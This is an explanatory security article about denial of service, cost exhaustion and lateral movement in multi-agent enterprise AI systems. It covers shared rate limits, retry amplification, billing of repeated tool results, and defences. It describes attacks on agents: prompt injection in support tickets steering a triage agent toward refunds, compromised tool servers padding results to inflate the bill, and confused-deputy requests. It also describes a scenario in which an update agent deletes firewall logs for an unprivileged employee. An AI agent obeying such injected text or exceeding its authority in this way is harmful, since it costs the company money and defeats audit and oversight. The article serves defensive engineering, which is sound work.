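# Denial of service, cost exhaustion and lateral movement through misconfigured tools in multi-agent enterprise systems

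## What do agents in an enterprise system share?

A multi-agent enterprise system is a group of AI agents that a company runs on shared accounts, tools and business software. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions step by step and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function or remote service that an agent can call, for example to search, query a database or make a payment. Someone who controls a single input to the system may be able to block other agents (denial of service), make the company pay for large amounts of useless model work (cost exhaustion, or denial of wallet), or reach systems that the agent receiving the input was not meant to access (lateral movement).

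Companies can already buy agents with this kind of reach. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) describes Meta's Business Agent, which takes payments and connects to the shop platform Shopify and the ticketing system Zendesk. The article also cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from under 5% at the start of the year. It predicts that such products will fail in ordinary ways, by refunding the wrong person, changing a price or editing a customer record, all of which the agent would have the authority to do.

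A company that sells goods online might run three agents. The triage agent reads and sorts support tickets, which anyone outside the company can write. The records agent reads and edits customer records, and the finance agent issues refunds. All three share one account with a model provider. This kind of set-up is ordinary. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* includes sample code in which a triage agent passes conversations to a billing agent and a refund agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five partner agencies, describes an attack on a similar system. In its scenario, an agent sorts support tickets with the help of a third-party scheduling component. An attacker compromises the component and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The scenario is hypothetical, but each weakness in it is common.

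### One run, step by step

Suppose a customer writes that a parcel never arrived and asks for a refund. The ticket first goes to the host, the software that runs an agent. The host assembles each model input, passes on tool calls and can enforce limits. A run consists of every model call and tool call that follows for this ticket, including those of agents that take over part of the work.

OpenAI's *Function calling* divides tool use into five steps. The host sends the model a request containing the ticket, the company's instructions and a list of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments, in this case the order look-up and the order number. The host's own code runs the look-up. The host then sends the model a second request that repeats the tool definitions, the ticket and the tool call, and adds the result.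 Finally, the model writes an answer, or it asks for another tool and the cycle repeats.

A tool call is only text until the host turns it into a query or a payment, so the host always has a chance to refuse it. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) places its defence at this point. In this design, every model call and tool call must pass through a gateway inside the host, and the agent cannot bypass the gateway because the platform keeps the backend credentials.

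The fourth step also costs money. Providers bill model use in text tokens, which are units of text often shorter than a word. A result that the host keeps in the conversation counts as input again at each later call. Tool definitions also count as input, so a long list of tools adds to the bill even in a run that uses none of them.

Many companies connect their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. The July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own. It also says that a human should always be able to deny a call, but this is a recommendation, and a host with no such human still conforms. In MCP's architecture, the host keeps the full conversation and enforces the security rules. Each tool server should receive only the context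 it needs and should not be able to see into other servers. This isolation applies between servers, but results from all of them can still end up together in one model input inside the host.

When the triage agent cannot finish the job alone, an orchestrator, the component that assigns work to agents, passes the job to another agent. OpenAI describes two ways to do this. In a handoff, control moves to the specialist, so the finance agent would reply to the customer. Alternatively, a manager agent calls the specialist as if it were a tool and stays in charge of the reply. Either way, the second agent extends the run with its own cycle of model and tool calls, which the company pays for, and it starts from text that reached it through the first agent. If that text includes the ticket or a summary of it, the input of an agent that can pay out money now contains an outsider's words, even though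 the outsider never addressed that agent and may not know it exists.

### The four things in common

Agents need the model account for every step, and the provider limits its use in two ways. A rate limit caps calls or text tokens over a short period, such as a minute. A quota caps total use or spending over a longer period, such as a day or a month. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets both for the organisation as a whole. On the three standard tiers, an organisation may spend at most $500, $1,000 or $200,000 a month and send Claude Opus 5.5 at most 4,000 to 13,000 requests a minute, depending on the tier. OpenAI likewise sets its rate limits for organisations and projects rather than individual users, and some of its models share a single limit. Unless the company divides the account itself, the triage agent and the finance agent share the same limits.

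The agents also share tools. Several may call the same customer database through the same tool server, and every caller then gets whatever access the company has given that server. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), gives the example of a server for GitHub, the code-hosting service. Users granted it blanket access to act on their behalf, and its tools could obtain read and write access to both private and public repositories, so a malicious or compromised tool could read private content and publish it. The NSA also noted in May 2026 that MCP had no support for exchanging role-based permissions when a connection starts, and that many implementations had no authentication at all. Under those conditions, the triage agent would have the same access to the database as the records agent.

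An agent's credentials determine what its calls can reach. An access token is a credential that lets its holder call a service, and its scope is the set of actions and data it permits. Software often holds its credentials through a service account, an identity that belongs to software rather than a person. Model accounts also work this way. At Anthropic, a service account's key has that account's permissions, and some keys cover the whole organisation while others cover a single workspace, a subdivision of it. Giving all three agents one service account saves effort, but it gives the most exposed agent the rights of the most powerful one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations share across agents, protect poorly or never change, and that actions under a trusted agent's identity leave audit logs that look legitimate. If the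 three agents shared one identity, the log might not show which of them had acted.

The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, contrasts agents with traditional service accounts, which have a fixed scope, because text that an agent reads can change its behaviour. But an agent's credential can have a fixed scope too. The difference is that a stranger's text can determine which of the permitted actions an agent takes, which rarely happens in conventional software. A scope that was harmless for a nightly billing script, which only ever made one kind of call, may therefore be dangerous for an agent.

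Finally, the agents share messages and records. The triage agent writes a summary, the records agent stores it in a customer's file, and a week later the finance agent reads the file. The NSA calls this implicit trust, where one agent takes another's output as valid without checking it, and lists it among the risks of agent systems. A summary in the company's database looks like the company wrote it, even if half of it came from the ticket. This is probably the easiest of the four shared resources to overlook, since nobody grants it and it exists as soon as one agent can write where another reads.

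### Three permissions that look like one

When an administrator connects a tool to an agent, the settings page usually has a single setting for whether the agent may use it. Granting this permission also tends to let the tool's output influence the agent's later steps, and to let the system spend money or act on other systems as a result.

In the main scenario of *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a company has already approved a remote document service, and an attacker gains control of what the service returns. The tool's address, name and description stay the same, so it correctly passes an identity check. The attacker's text still enters the conversation, and if the host keeps it there, the company may pay for it repeatedly. Approval of a service is therefore weak evidence about any particular result it returns. Checking the format of a result adds little, since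 a correctly formatted result can still be padded, false or misleading.

Because results influence an agent's later steps, they can carry prompt injection, which is text in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. A ticket that contains such text could lead the triage agent to mark a complaint as approved for refund. A result can also steer a run without giving any instruction, for example by being very long, reporting an error that invites another attempt, or mentioning that a further page is available. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attack that runs up the bill does not need to change the agent's task. A filter that looks only for injected instructions would therefore miss some attacks.

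A defender cannot simply withdraw the second permission, because an agent that ignored tool results could not look up an order and then act on what it found. The defender can restrict the third permission much more, because the host can base decisions about spending and actions on evidence that the ticket's author does not control. The host that Chen and colleagues describe confirms that a step is complete by checking the business application itself, such as its order records or transaction status, instead of accepting the agent's report as proof.

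Such a restriction can be small. For example, OpenAI advises that if the application already knows which order is in question, the developer should have ordinary code supply the order number instead of asking the model to fill it in when it calls the refund tool. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also improves security, because no wording in the ticket can then redirect the refund to another order. The wording could still trigger a refund that the customer does not deserve, so the company would need a separate rule for whether to pay.

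The tool trust boundary is the point at which a system decides what a tool, its results or its caller may cause to happen next. In a carelessly built system, this boundary is hard to find because no part of the code makes that decision. The model proposes a call, the host executes it, and the result goes back into the model's input, without anyone having chosen to allow these steps.

### Misconfiguration without a fault

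Most of the settings behind these problems work as designed but grant more than the task needs, which is what "misconfiguration" means here. Two of the Australian Signals Directorate's examples are a calendar assistant that can see everybody's meetings, not just those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Both would pass a functional test. Defaults can have the same effect. Anthropic lets a company divide its account into workspaces with their own limits, but a workspace without its own limit gets that of the whole organisation, and the default workspace cannot have its own spend limit. If a company creates a workspace for each agent but sets no limits on them, it can see each agent's usage separately, but one agent can still use up the whole organisation's limit.

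In the online shop, the gap between need and grant might look like this.

| Part of the system | What the work needs | What a loose setting grants |
|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | Read new tickets, assign a category, pass them on | The service account of the records agent, with every customer file |
| Records agent | Read and edit the file of the customer in the current ticket | Read and edit any file |
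| Finance agent | Refund one order, up to its price, after a check | Refund any amount at the request of any other agent |
| Model account | A share of the limits for each agent | The organisation's full limits for whichever agent calls first |

Every entry in the right-hand column makes the system easier to build, because no employee has to work out in advance which files a ticket will involve and no run stops halfway for lack of a permission. A permission that was reasonable when granted can also become unsafe later. In the support-ticket scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, the system sets the agent's permissions at start-up and keeps relying on them after the attacker has taken over a component. The NSA describes a similar problem with tools that change purpose: a developer might deploy a simple weather service without restrictions, and a colleague might later reuse it to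 handle sensitive data about the people or equipment at a location.

### Who the attacker may be

The least privileged attacker is an outsider with no account, who can only submit a ticket and wait for an agent to read it. Chen and colleagues assume a somewhat more capable attacker, who can manipulate documents, database records, error messages and tool outputs but cannot alter the host, its budgets or its rules.

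A low-privilege employee starts from a better position, because staff can often address an internal agent directly. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an update agent has broad write access to the company's devices to install patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to delete the logs, so it does, and the system does not check whether the employee has that permission too.

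Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has legitimate rights, and someone who lacks those rights gets it to use them. SC Media recounts that Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the case of a compiler, a program that translates source code, which had permission to write to a directory of billing files. A user told the compiler to put its output there, and it overwrote the billing data. The compiler worked correctly, but it could not separate its own authority from the user's. The finance agent is in the same position if it pays whenever another agent asks. An employee who cannot issue refunds may only need to persuade an agent that can, possibly through a third agent that passes the request along.

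The third possible attacker operates, or has broken into, a tool service that the company already uses. Zhang and colleagues define this attacker as someone who controls what the service returns and can adapt it to incoming requests, but holds none of the company's credentials and cannot run code on its machines. The attacker sees only the parts of the conversation that the agent includes in its requests. The service could be as ordinary as a parcel tracker, and the company would have approved it long before the attack.

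## How can one agent use up the limits that others depend on?

An outsider who can only submit tickets may still be able to stop the finance agent from paying refunds. The model provider counts all three agents' calls against one limit, so if the triage agent makes too many, the provider starts refusing the finance agent's calls too. A flood of ordinary-looking tickets would be enough to cause this, without any prompt injection. A fault in the triage agent would have the same effect, even with no attacker involved.

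Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe how agents can use up a shared limit by accident. In their example, a company gives a team of agents a daily pool of credit for calls to a service. Each agent calls whenever that helps its own task, the pool runs out well before the reset, and every agent stalls, including those that used little. They also cite GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a renewable resource such as a fishery. Under neutral instructions, the models quickly depleted it in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. Reid and colleagues want the shared infrastructure to enforce the limit, because agents may weigh an instruction to conserve differently from what its author intended.

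### The token bucket

Anthropic enforces its rate limits with a token bucket. The "tokens" in this algorithm are permits to make a call, not text tokens or access tokens. The bucket gains *r* permits a second until it holds *B*, and each call removes one. When the bucket is empty, the service refuses the call, usually with the status code 429 ("too many requests"). The service therefore admits at most *B* + *rT* calls in any period of *T* seconds.

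For a limit of 600 calls a minute, *r* is 10 a second, and *B* determines how large a burst can get through. If *B* is 600, an idle caller can make 600 calls at once and another 600 over the next minute. If *B* is 10, it can make 10 at once and must then keep to 10 a second. Anthropic warns that it may enforce 60 requests a minute as one a second, so an agent can be refused even when its total for the minute is low.

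Some services use a simpler rule. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for agents' access to tools, includes one that counts the calls accepted from each pair of key and network address in a recent window and refuses more once the count reaches a maximum. Two agents with different keys would have separate counts, but if they shared a key and ran on the same machine, they would share a count, and one agent's calls could cause the other's to be refused.

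Providers usually apply several limits at once, and reaching any one of them stops the calls. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, an organisation may send Claude Opus 5.5 at most 2 million input text tokens a minute. If each request contained 50,000 new text tokens, 40 requests would exhaust that limit, just 1% of the number the tier allows. An attacker who can make the triage agent read very long material therefore needs few calls. Text cached from earlier requests does not count towards this limit, which helps with repeated instructions but not with new tickets. OpenAI counts either a request's estimated size or the developer's maximum output length, whichever is larger, so a carelessly high maximum can use up the allowance with text that the model never writes.

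Even below these limits, OpenAI refuses calls when traffic rises too quickly, and Anthropic restricts how fast an organisation's use of a model may grow. Because Anthropic measures this growth across the organisation, a surge from the triage agent can lead it to refuse the finance agent's calls.

### Who shares a limit

When one agent floods a service with calls, how many others it affects depends on whether the service counts calls by user, workspace or whole customer organisation. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint* describes limits for each customer account on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. Mistral's *Usage limits* describes limits for each workspace. Among business platforms, GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* describes limits that mostly apply to each user, while Salesforce, whose software many companies use for customer records, counts calls by customer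 organisation.

| Service | What shares one limit | How a company can separate its agents |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All of an organisation's calls to the same model, or to a group of older models | Cap individual workspaces, or use models with separate limits |
| OpenAI | All calls from an organisation, and within it from a project; some models share a limit | Give agents separate projects with their own limits |
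| AWS Bedrock | All calls from one account to one model in one region | Use separate accounts, models or regions |
| Mistral | All calls from one workspace | Give each agent a workspace |
| Salesforce | Nearly all software that calls the company's Salesforce organisation within 24 hours | Limit each agent before its calls reach Salesforce |
| GitHub | All apps and scripts that act for one user | Install the agent as an app with its own allowance |

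Moving the triage agent to a different model is probably the cheapest way to separate its limit from the one other agents use, since sorting tickets rarely needs the strongest model. The administrator first has to check which models share a limit. At Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 all draw on one limit, so moving the agent from one of them to another would not give it a separate limit.

### The online shop under load

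Suppose the shop's account allows 600 calls a minute, and the records and finance agents together need 140. An attacker's tickets drive the triage agent to 5,800 attempts a minute, bringing the total to 5,940. The bucket does not distinguish between callers, so if the attempts arrive evenly mixed, each has the same chance of success, 600 in 5,940, or about 10%. The records and finance agents get about 14 of their 140 calls through.

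Most tasks do worse than that because they need several calls in a row. If a refund takes five model calls and the agent gives up at the first refusal, about one refund in 100,000 goes through. With up to three attempts per call, about one in 650 does. Evenly mixed traffic is a simplifying assumption, and if the triage agent called in bursts, other agents could get calls through in the gaps. However, OpenAI counts refused requests towards the limit too, so a flood of requests there could leave fewer than 600 useful calls.

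In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) describe accidentally causing this kind of contention by starting 11 coding agents at once on one Anthropic key and one network proxy. Three agents failed partway through, after using about 45,000 tokens each. Two had lost their connections and one had received a gateway error, so the incident is evidence of a problem on a shared route, not of an exhausted rate limit.

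They then tested a rate limit directly, on a simulated provider that allowed 50 calls a minute. Five agents ran without failures, but when there were ten, every one failed. The simulated agents stopped at the first unrecoverable error. This is harsher than usual, since the official client libraries of providers such as OpenAI retry automatically. Still, the result shows how abruptly a shared limit can become disabling as agents are added.

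### Separate allowances and what they waste

The shop can protect the other two agents by capping the triage agent. Anthropic gives the example of an organisation with a limit of 40,000 input text tokens a minute that caps one workspace at 30,000. The other workspaces can always use the remaining 10,000, plus whatever the capped workspace doesn't use. In the shop, capping the triage agent at 450 calls a minute would leave at least 150 for the other two agents, which together need 140.

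Capping the triage agent can leave capacity unused. During a postal strike, many genuine tickets might arrive while the records and finance agents make only 40 calls a minute. The triage agent would stop at 450, and 110 calls a minute would go unused while customers waited. Dividing the whole limit into fixed shares would waste more, because the records agent could not use the finance agent's spare calls either.

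Caps can also fail to protect agents from each other. Anthropic allows workspace limits that add up to more than the organisation's limit, which still applies. If the shop capped all three agents at 450 calls, any two could use up the 600 calls and leave the third with none.

Fair queuing avoids most of the waste. A gateway in front of the provider keeps a separate queue for each agent and takes one call from each in turn, skipping empty queues. If the records agent needs 90 calls a minute and the finance agent needs 50, both stay below an equal third of the limit and get all the calls they need. The triage agent gets the other 460, or all 600 when the others are idle. Its excess calls wait in its own queue, which needs a maximum length so that old attack traffic does not delay genuine tickets for hours. The company has to run this gateway itself and route every agent's calls through it.

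Counting calls is fair only if the calls are about the same size. According to *Equinox* (2025), most production model servers take requests in order of arrival, so heavy requests can crowd out other clients. An earlier scheduler, the Virtual Token Counter, balances text tokens between clients instead. But *Equinox* shows that requests with equal text-token counts can load the hardware very differently.

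Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, point out that treating each call equally is also not enough for agents, because delays add up over a chain of dependent calls. They define an agent's slowdown as its time on shared servers, including waiting, divided by the time the same work would take alone, and then adjust this for what an equal division of the servers would have given. Their scheduler, Duru, prioritizes the agents that have fallen furthest behind. It reduced the 99th-percentile adjusted slowdown by 44.4% on average, with 91.8% to 127.4% of the throughput of the best existing system.

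Lee and colleagues tested ordinary workloads, not attacks. Their standard of fairness gives each task an equal share regardless of how many agents it starts, so an attacker would gain nothing by making one task start more agents. But a hundred tickets would still count as a hundred tasks, so the shop would have to set shares by agent or by customer to limit a flood of tickets.

A company can also buy reserved capacity, which mainly protects it from other companies' demand. AWS explains that its on-demand customers share a common pool, so it may refuse calls even when an account is within its quota. Reserved capacity protects the shop's finance agent from its triage agent only if the shop dedicates the reservation to the finance agent, and then the shop generally pays for it even on days without refunds. For work that can wait, both OpenAI and Anthropic offer batch processing with separate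 limits. That could suit a simple overnight sorting of tickets, but not an agent that needs an answer before its next step.

### How refusals produce more calls

Software usually treats a refusal as temporary and tries again. In an agent system, several layers may retry independently. The provider's client library retries the call, the framework retries if the library's attempts fail, and the orchestrator restarts the step if the framework's attempts fail. With up to three attempts at each layer, one request can become 27 calls (3 × 3 × 3). AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* gives the example of five such layers, which multiply the load on a failing database by 243.

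Developers can nest retry loops without noticing. *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026) reports that Spring AI, a popular framework, passes a default of three retries to OpenAI's client library. A developer who wraps the framework's call in a general-purpose retry tool adds a second retry loop around the first.

The full 27 calls occur only when every attempt fails. If a share *p* of attempts fails and a layer makes up to *m* attempts per call, it makes an average of 1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*^(*m*−1) attempts. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) raises this average to the power of the number of layers to get an upper bound on the increase in traffic. For three layers with up to four attempts each, the bound is 2.85 times the original traffic when 30% of attempts fail, and 6.59 times when half do.

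In the shop, about 90% of attempts fail. If the triage agent retries immediately, with a maximum of 27 attempts per request, it makes about nine on average, because one usually succeeds before the limit of 27. So about 620 requests a minute, barely more than the rate limit, can sustain the 5,800 attempts. About 94% of those requests eventually succeed, while the records and finance agents lose 90% of theirs if they do not retry. AWS calls retries "selfish" because the caller that retries most takes capacity from the others.

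The overload can also outlast its cause. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It refuses 100, which clients retry a second later on top of the new traffic, so refusals grow by 100 every second. Even if new traffic then falls to 9,000, the overload may continue, because the server also uses resources on requests it will refuse.

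An agent's model can add another layer of retries, since it receives the refusal and determines the next step. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) compared two wordings in 24 rate-limit scenarios with five OpenAI models. When the message only advised waiting before a retry, the models recovered in 6% of trials and made 0.37 tool calls on average. When it told them to wait a few seconds and call the named tool again, they recovered in 88% and made 1.42 calls. The clearer message is better for the task but produces almost four times as many calls, so it needs to be paired with a firm limit.

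### Retrying without adding to the load

The basic remedy is exponential backoff with jitter, which means doubling the wait after each failure and adding a random delay. With a base of one second, the first three waits might be 1–2, 2–3 and 4–5 seconds. Without the random delay, agents that the provider refused at the same moment would all retry together. If the refusal includes a waiting time, OpenAI advises treating it as a minimum and still adding a random delay.

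The host also has to recognise refusals that waiting will not fix. When an organisation reaches its monthly spend cap, Anthropic returns the same status code and error type as for a rate limit but gives no waiting time, and every retry fails until access resumes. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) proposes retrying only when the stated wait is a minute or less. If the wait is longer, the host should switch to another model or stop and tell the user. It should never retry when the plan's allowance is used up.

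Backoff slows retries but does not stop layers from multiplying them, so AWS recommends retrying at a single point in the stack. OpenAI advises developers who manage their own retries to turn off those in its client library or count them towards the same limit. Google suggests a retry budget for a whole server process, such as 60 retries a minute, after which failed requests are not retried. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes a token bucket for this purpose, in which each retry uses up permits and successful requests restore them.

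An agent system can apply the same idea to a run. For example, the host could allow ten retries for a whole refund, shared by every agent that works on it. A run with five model calls could then make at most 15 attempts, instead of the 135 that three nested retry layers would allow. The drawback is that a brief outage at the provider will end some legitimate runs that one more attempt would have saved.

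Removing retries altogether would be worse. When Agyemang and colleagues switched off the shared retry function in their gateway, 7 of 11 simulated agents died, compared with none when every function was on. The gateway also limited simultaneous calls, but 9 agents died when that was the only function on. The numbers are small, and the full system lost 18% of its agents in another test of the same scenario. That variation is too small to explain the benefit of coordinated retries, but it could explain the differences between the gateway's other functions.

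Payment retries need separate care because a call can time out after the refund has gone through, and the finance agent might refund the customer twice if it tries again. *OpenPort Protocol* has clients reuse an identifier when they retry an action that changes data, so that a delayed retry cannot repeat its effect.

A circuit breaker temporarily stops all calls when too many fail. The one in Agyemang and colleagues' gateway refuses all requests for ten seconds once at least half of recent requests have failed, then lets one test call through. If that call succeeds, normal traffic resumes. AWS is wary of circuit breakers because they are hard to test and can prolong recovery, so it prefers to limit retries.

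If the agents in the shop shared a breaker, the triage agent's refused requests would push the failure rate to about 90% and open the breaker for all of them. The finance agent would then lose even its remaining 10%. Giving each agent its own breaker avoids this.

### Daily limits in connected systems

Agents can also exhaust the limits of the business software they call, which can disrupt programs that have nothing to do with AI. Salesforce allows a company on its Enterprise edition 100,000 calls in any 24 hours, plus 1,000 for each standard user licence, so a company with 15 licences gets 115,000. Nearly all calls to the company's organisation count towards this one limit. If the online shop kept its customer records in Salesforce, its agents might share the limit with the programs that import orders and update the accounts.

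Westerman (2024) explains in *API Limits and Monitoring Your API Usage* that Salesforce lets a company exceed its daily API call limit when that is safe, for instance when a runaway process makes too many calls. If use keeps growing and reaches a second, higher limit, Salesforce blocks all further calls until use over the preceding 24 hours falls below the daily limit again.

That rolling window makes recovery slow. An agent making 600 calls a minute would use up 115,000 calls in about 3 hours and 12 minutes. If other software made no calls and blocked calls did not count, the block would last almost 21 hours, because the total would not start to fall until the agent's first calls were a day old. Stopping the agent at once would not shorten the block, so the company would have to buy more calls or wait. By contrast, a bucket that refills at 10 permits a second recovers within moments of the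 flood ending.

Slow calls can cause refusals sooner, because a production organisation can have only 25 calls of 20 seconds or longer in progress at a time. An agent that sends a few dozen broad searches could reach that limit while barely adding to the daily count.

On GitHub, an agent can use up its own users' request limit. A user normally has 5,000 requests an hour, shared by everything that acts for that user. Some company-owned apps have a higher limit of 15,000. If such an app makes 10,000 requests for a developer, it can keep going, but the developer's own scripts have no requests left. An agent that GitHub treats as a separate app installation has its own limit of at least 5,000. GitHub may also ban an integration that keeps sending requests, including retries, while it is over the limit, and the ban could last beyond the hourly reset.

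Westerman recommends a dedicated user for each program that connects to Salesforce, and email alerts when use passes chosen thresholds. Both help the shop find the agent responsible, but neither divides the allowance between agents, because Salesforce does not count calls by user. The shop would have to set separate limits in the tool server its agents call. For example, the server could refuse the triage agent's calls after 30,000 in a day to keep 85,000 for everything else.

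## Why can a single tool result be paid for many times?

An attacker who stays below every rate limit can still run up the bill. This attack, called denial of wallet, is older than AI agents. It comes from serverless computing, where a cloud provider runs a customer's small programs, called functions, on demand and charges for the running time. A flood of requests that would crash an ordinary server makes a serverless platform run more copies of the function, so the service stays up and the customer's bill grows.

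Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, defined the attack as deliberately and continually making large numbers of calls to such functions until the victim's money runs out. Other writers had called it "denial of capital" or a "financial exhaustion attack". Nobody had publicly recorded a case, so Kelly and colleagues simulated the cost. In their example, 1,000 machines each send 2,000 requests an hour to a function that shrinks uploaded photos, which costs the victim roughly $40,000 a month. They called such slow senders "leeches". Their traffic can pass for that of real customers, and no single sender exceeds a limit. They also found that the attacker can make each call more expensive by sending larger photos, which raised the function's running time from 0.24 to 9.9 seconds.

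*A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) still describes denial of wallet as an attack that does financial damage without disrupting the service. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for AI applications, applies the term to AI services that charge by use. It describes attackers who start a high volume of operations, but an attacker targeting an agent may need far fewer, because one request can lead to dozens of model calls.

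### How one result returns to the bill

Suppose an agent in the online shop looks up a parcel after its first model call and then makes 19 more model calls. If the host keeps the tracking result in the conversation, it sends that result to the model with each of those 19 calls, and the provider charges for it each time. Zhang and colleagues call such text "persistent billable state".

The total follows from adding up the calls. Let *P* be the number of text tokens in the starting input, *T* the number in each tool result, and *N* the number of model calls. If each call but the last leads to one tool result, the first call contains *P* text tokens, the second *P* + *T*, the third *P* + 2*T*, and the last *P* + (*N* − 1)*T*. The sum is:

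Total input = *N* · *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 · *T*

With a starting input of 2,000 text tokens and results of 1,000 each, a run of 20 calls processes 40,000 + 190,000 = 230,000 text tokens. A run of 40 calls processes 80,000 + 780,000 = 860,000. Doubling the number of calls multiplies the total by about 3.7, because the second term grows with the square of *N*. The formula leaves out the model's own replies, which hosts usually also keep in the input.

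If the host carried only the latest result, the total would be *N* · *P* + (*N* − 1) · *T*, or 59,000 text tokens for 20 calls and 119,000 for 40. But an agent that must compare three orders needs all three look-up results, so deleting old results can make it fail.

Repeated billing is therefore normal in agent work. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a typical reasoning question in a single round. Input tokens were the main source of the cost, even with discounts for repeated text. A long, expensive run is weak evidence of an attack.

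The repeated charge applies even when the provider stores the conversation. OpenAI lets a host send a reference to an earlier response instead of the whole history, but still bills all the earlier input in the chain as input. Results from the provider's own tools can also be billed repeatedly. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, web search results count as input in later turns, on top of the fee for the search.

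Anthropic estimates that a research paper in a 500-kilobyte PDF comes to about 125,000 text tokens. If an agent fetched the paper after its first call and made 19 more calls that included it, the company would pay for almost 2.4 million text tokens of input for that one document. On Claude Opus 5.5, at $4 per million, this would cost $9.50 without caching.

The growth stops when the conversation fills the model's context window, the most text it can handle in one call, but that limit does little to protect the budget. With a window of one million text tokens, the run in the example could continue for almost 1,000 calls, process about 500 million text tokens in total, and cost about $2,000.

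### What prompt caching changes

Most of the input in a long run is text that the model has already processed. With prompt caching, the provider saves its intermediate calculations for the start of an input and charges less when a later call begins with the same text. At Anthropic, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it costs a tenth of the normal price on most models and a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI also charges 1.25 times the normal price for storage on its recent models, and a tenth or a twentieth of the normal price for reading.

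The table shows what the example costs at Claude Opus 5.5 prices if every call reads all the repeated text from the cache.

| | 20 calls | 40 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Text tokens processed, full history | 230,000 | 860,000 |
| Text tokens processed, latest result only | 59,000 | 119,000 |
| Input cost, full history, no caching | $0.92 | $3.44 |
| Input cost, full history, with caching | $0.15 | $0.37 |
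| Input cost, latest result only, no caching | $0.24 | $0.48 |
| Input cost, latest result only, starting input cached | $0.09 | $0.18 |

Caching makes the 40-call run about nine times cheaper. Without caching, keeping the full history over 40 calls costs about seven times as much as keeping only the latest result, and with caching it costs twice as much. The cost still rises faster than the number of calls, because each call reads a longer history than the one before. *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that caching does not reduce the number of text tokens the model processes.

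The discount also depends on conditions that systems often fail to meet. The start of the input has to match exactly, so a host that puts the current time at the top of its instructions loses the discount on everything after it. OpenAI warns that summarising or cutting the history can also reset the cache. If an agent using Anthropic's API waits more than five minutes for a slow tool or a human approval, the default cache entry expires. Storing the history again then costs 25% more than sending it without caching.

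*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much caching saved for agents that searched the web to answer research questions. The researchers ran 40 sessions for each of four models under each caching method and compared the cost with sessions in which they deliberately broke the cache. The best method cut the cost by 41% to 81%, depending on the model.

These savings came mostly from the agents' instructions, which were 10,000 tokens long and never changed. Caching only the instructions saved about as much as caching the whole conversation. In an attack that fills the conversation with long tool results, the savings would depend much more on whether the host caches those results. The range that Lumer and colleagues found is therefore only a rough guide to how much caching would save during an attack.

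### A test with 400 added text tokens

Zhang and colleagues tested the basic mechanism in a small experiment, keeping the user's task and the tool's name, description and settings the same. An agent had to use a single search tool to find a document identifier and an event summary in a three-page document. They ran eight sessions, two for each of four conditions, on a model listed as gpt-5.5 that they reached through a relay service.

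In one condition, the tool added 400 useless text tokens to its first result and then behaved normally. The next three model calls contained 404, 407 and 404 more input text tokens than the same calls in an ordinary session. A company in this position would pay for the addition three times.

When the tool added 400 text tokens to every result, the excess input grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214, as the formula predicts. By the fourth call, the input was 25% longer than in the ordinary session. When the host removed the additions before the next call, the excess disappeared.

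All eight sessions found the right answer, so someone who checked only the agent's work would have noticed nothing. The evidence is thin. Zhang and colleagues discarded the usage figures from two sessions because of unexplained jumps, which left only one usable session with additions to every result. But the mechanism is simple, and the figures fit it closely. The experiment does not show how much money an attacker could cost a company, because the agent stopped after reading three pages.

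### What longer attacks cost

Zhang and colleagues took their main measurements from 243 sessions on six families of models, where each session was one run by a single agent. They compared six kinds of attack with ordinary sessions. For each session, they divided the total input across all calls by the complete input of the first call. The highest ratio was 14,293, on Mistral-Large.

They also calculated what each session's input and output together would cost at the provider's list price. Of the 256 sessions in a slightly larger set, 69 attacks and nine ordinary sessions ran on models with a list price above zero. Of those attacks, 51 cost more than $0.10. The most expensive cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive ordinary session.

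| What the tool results do | Priced sessions | Mean cost | Highest cost | Above $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add useless text and prompt another call | 16 | $1.43 | $3.40 | 14 |
| Do the same in changing formats and lengths | 14 | $1.18 | $2.99 | 12 |
| Start small and grow later | 19 | $0.53 | $0.72 | 17 |
| Send the agent from one tool to the next | 3 | $0.48 | $1.07 | 2 |
| Grow on a schedule and stay inconclusive | 14 | $0.34 | $1.37 | 5 |
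| Prompt the model to write at length | 3 | $0.29 | $0.81 | 1 |
| Ordinary results | 9 | $0.01 | $0.03 | 0 |

The findings for chained tools and long answers each rest on only three priced sessions, so they are little more than examples. The attack with chained tools also altered the tools' descriptions, so the attacker needed more access than control of the tools' output.

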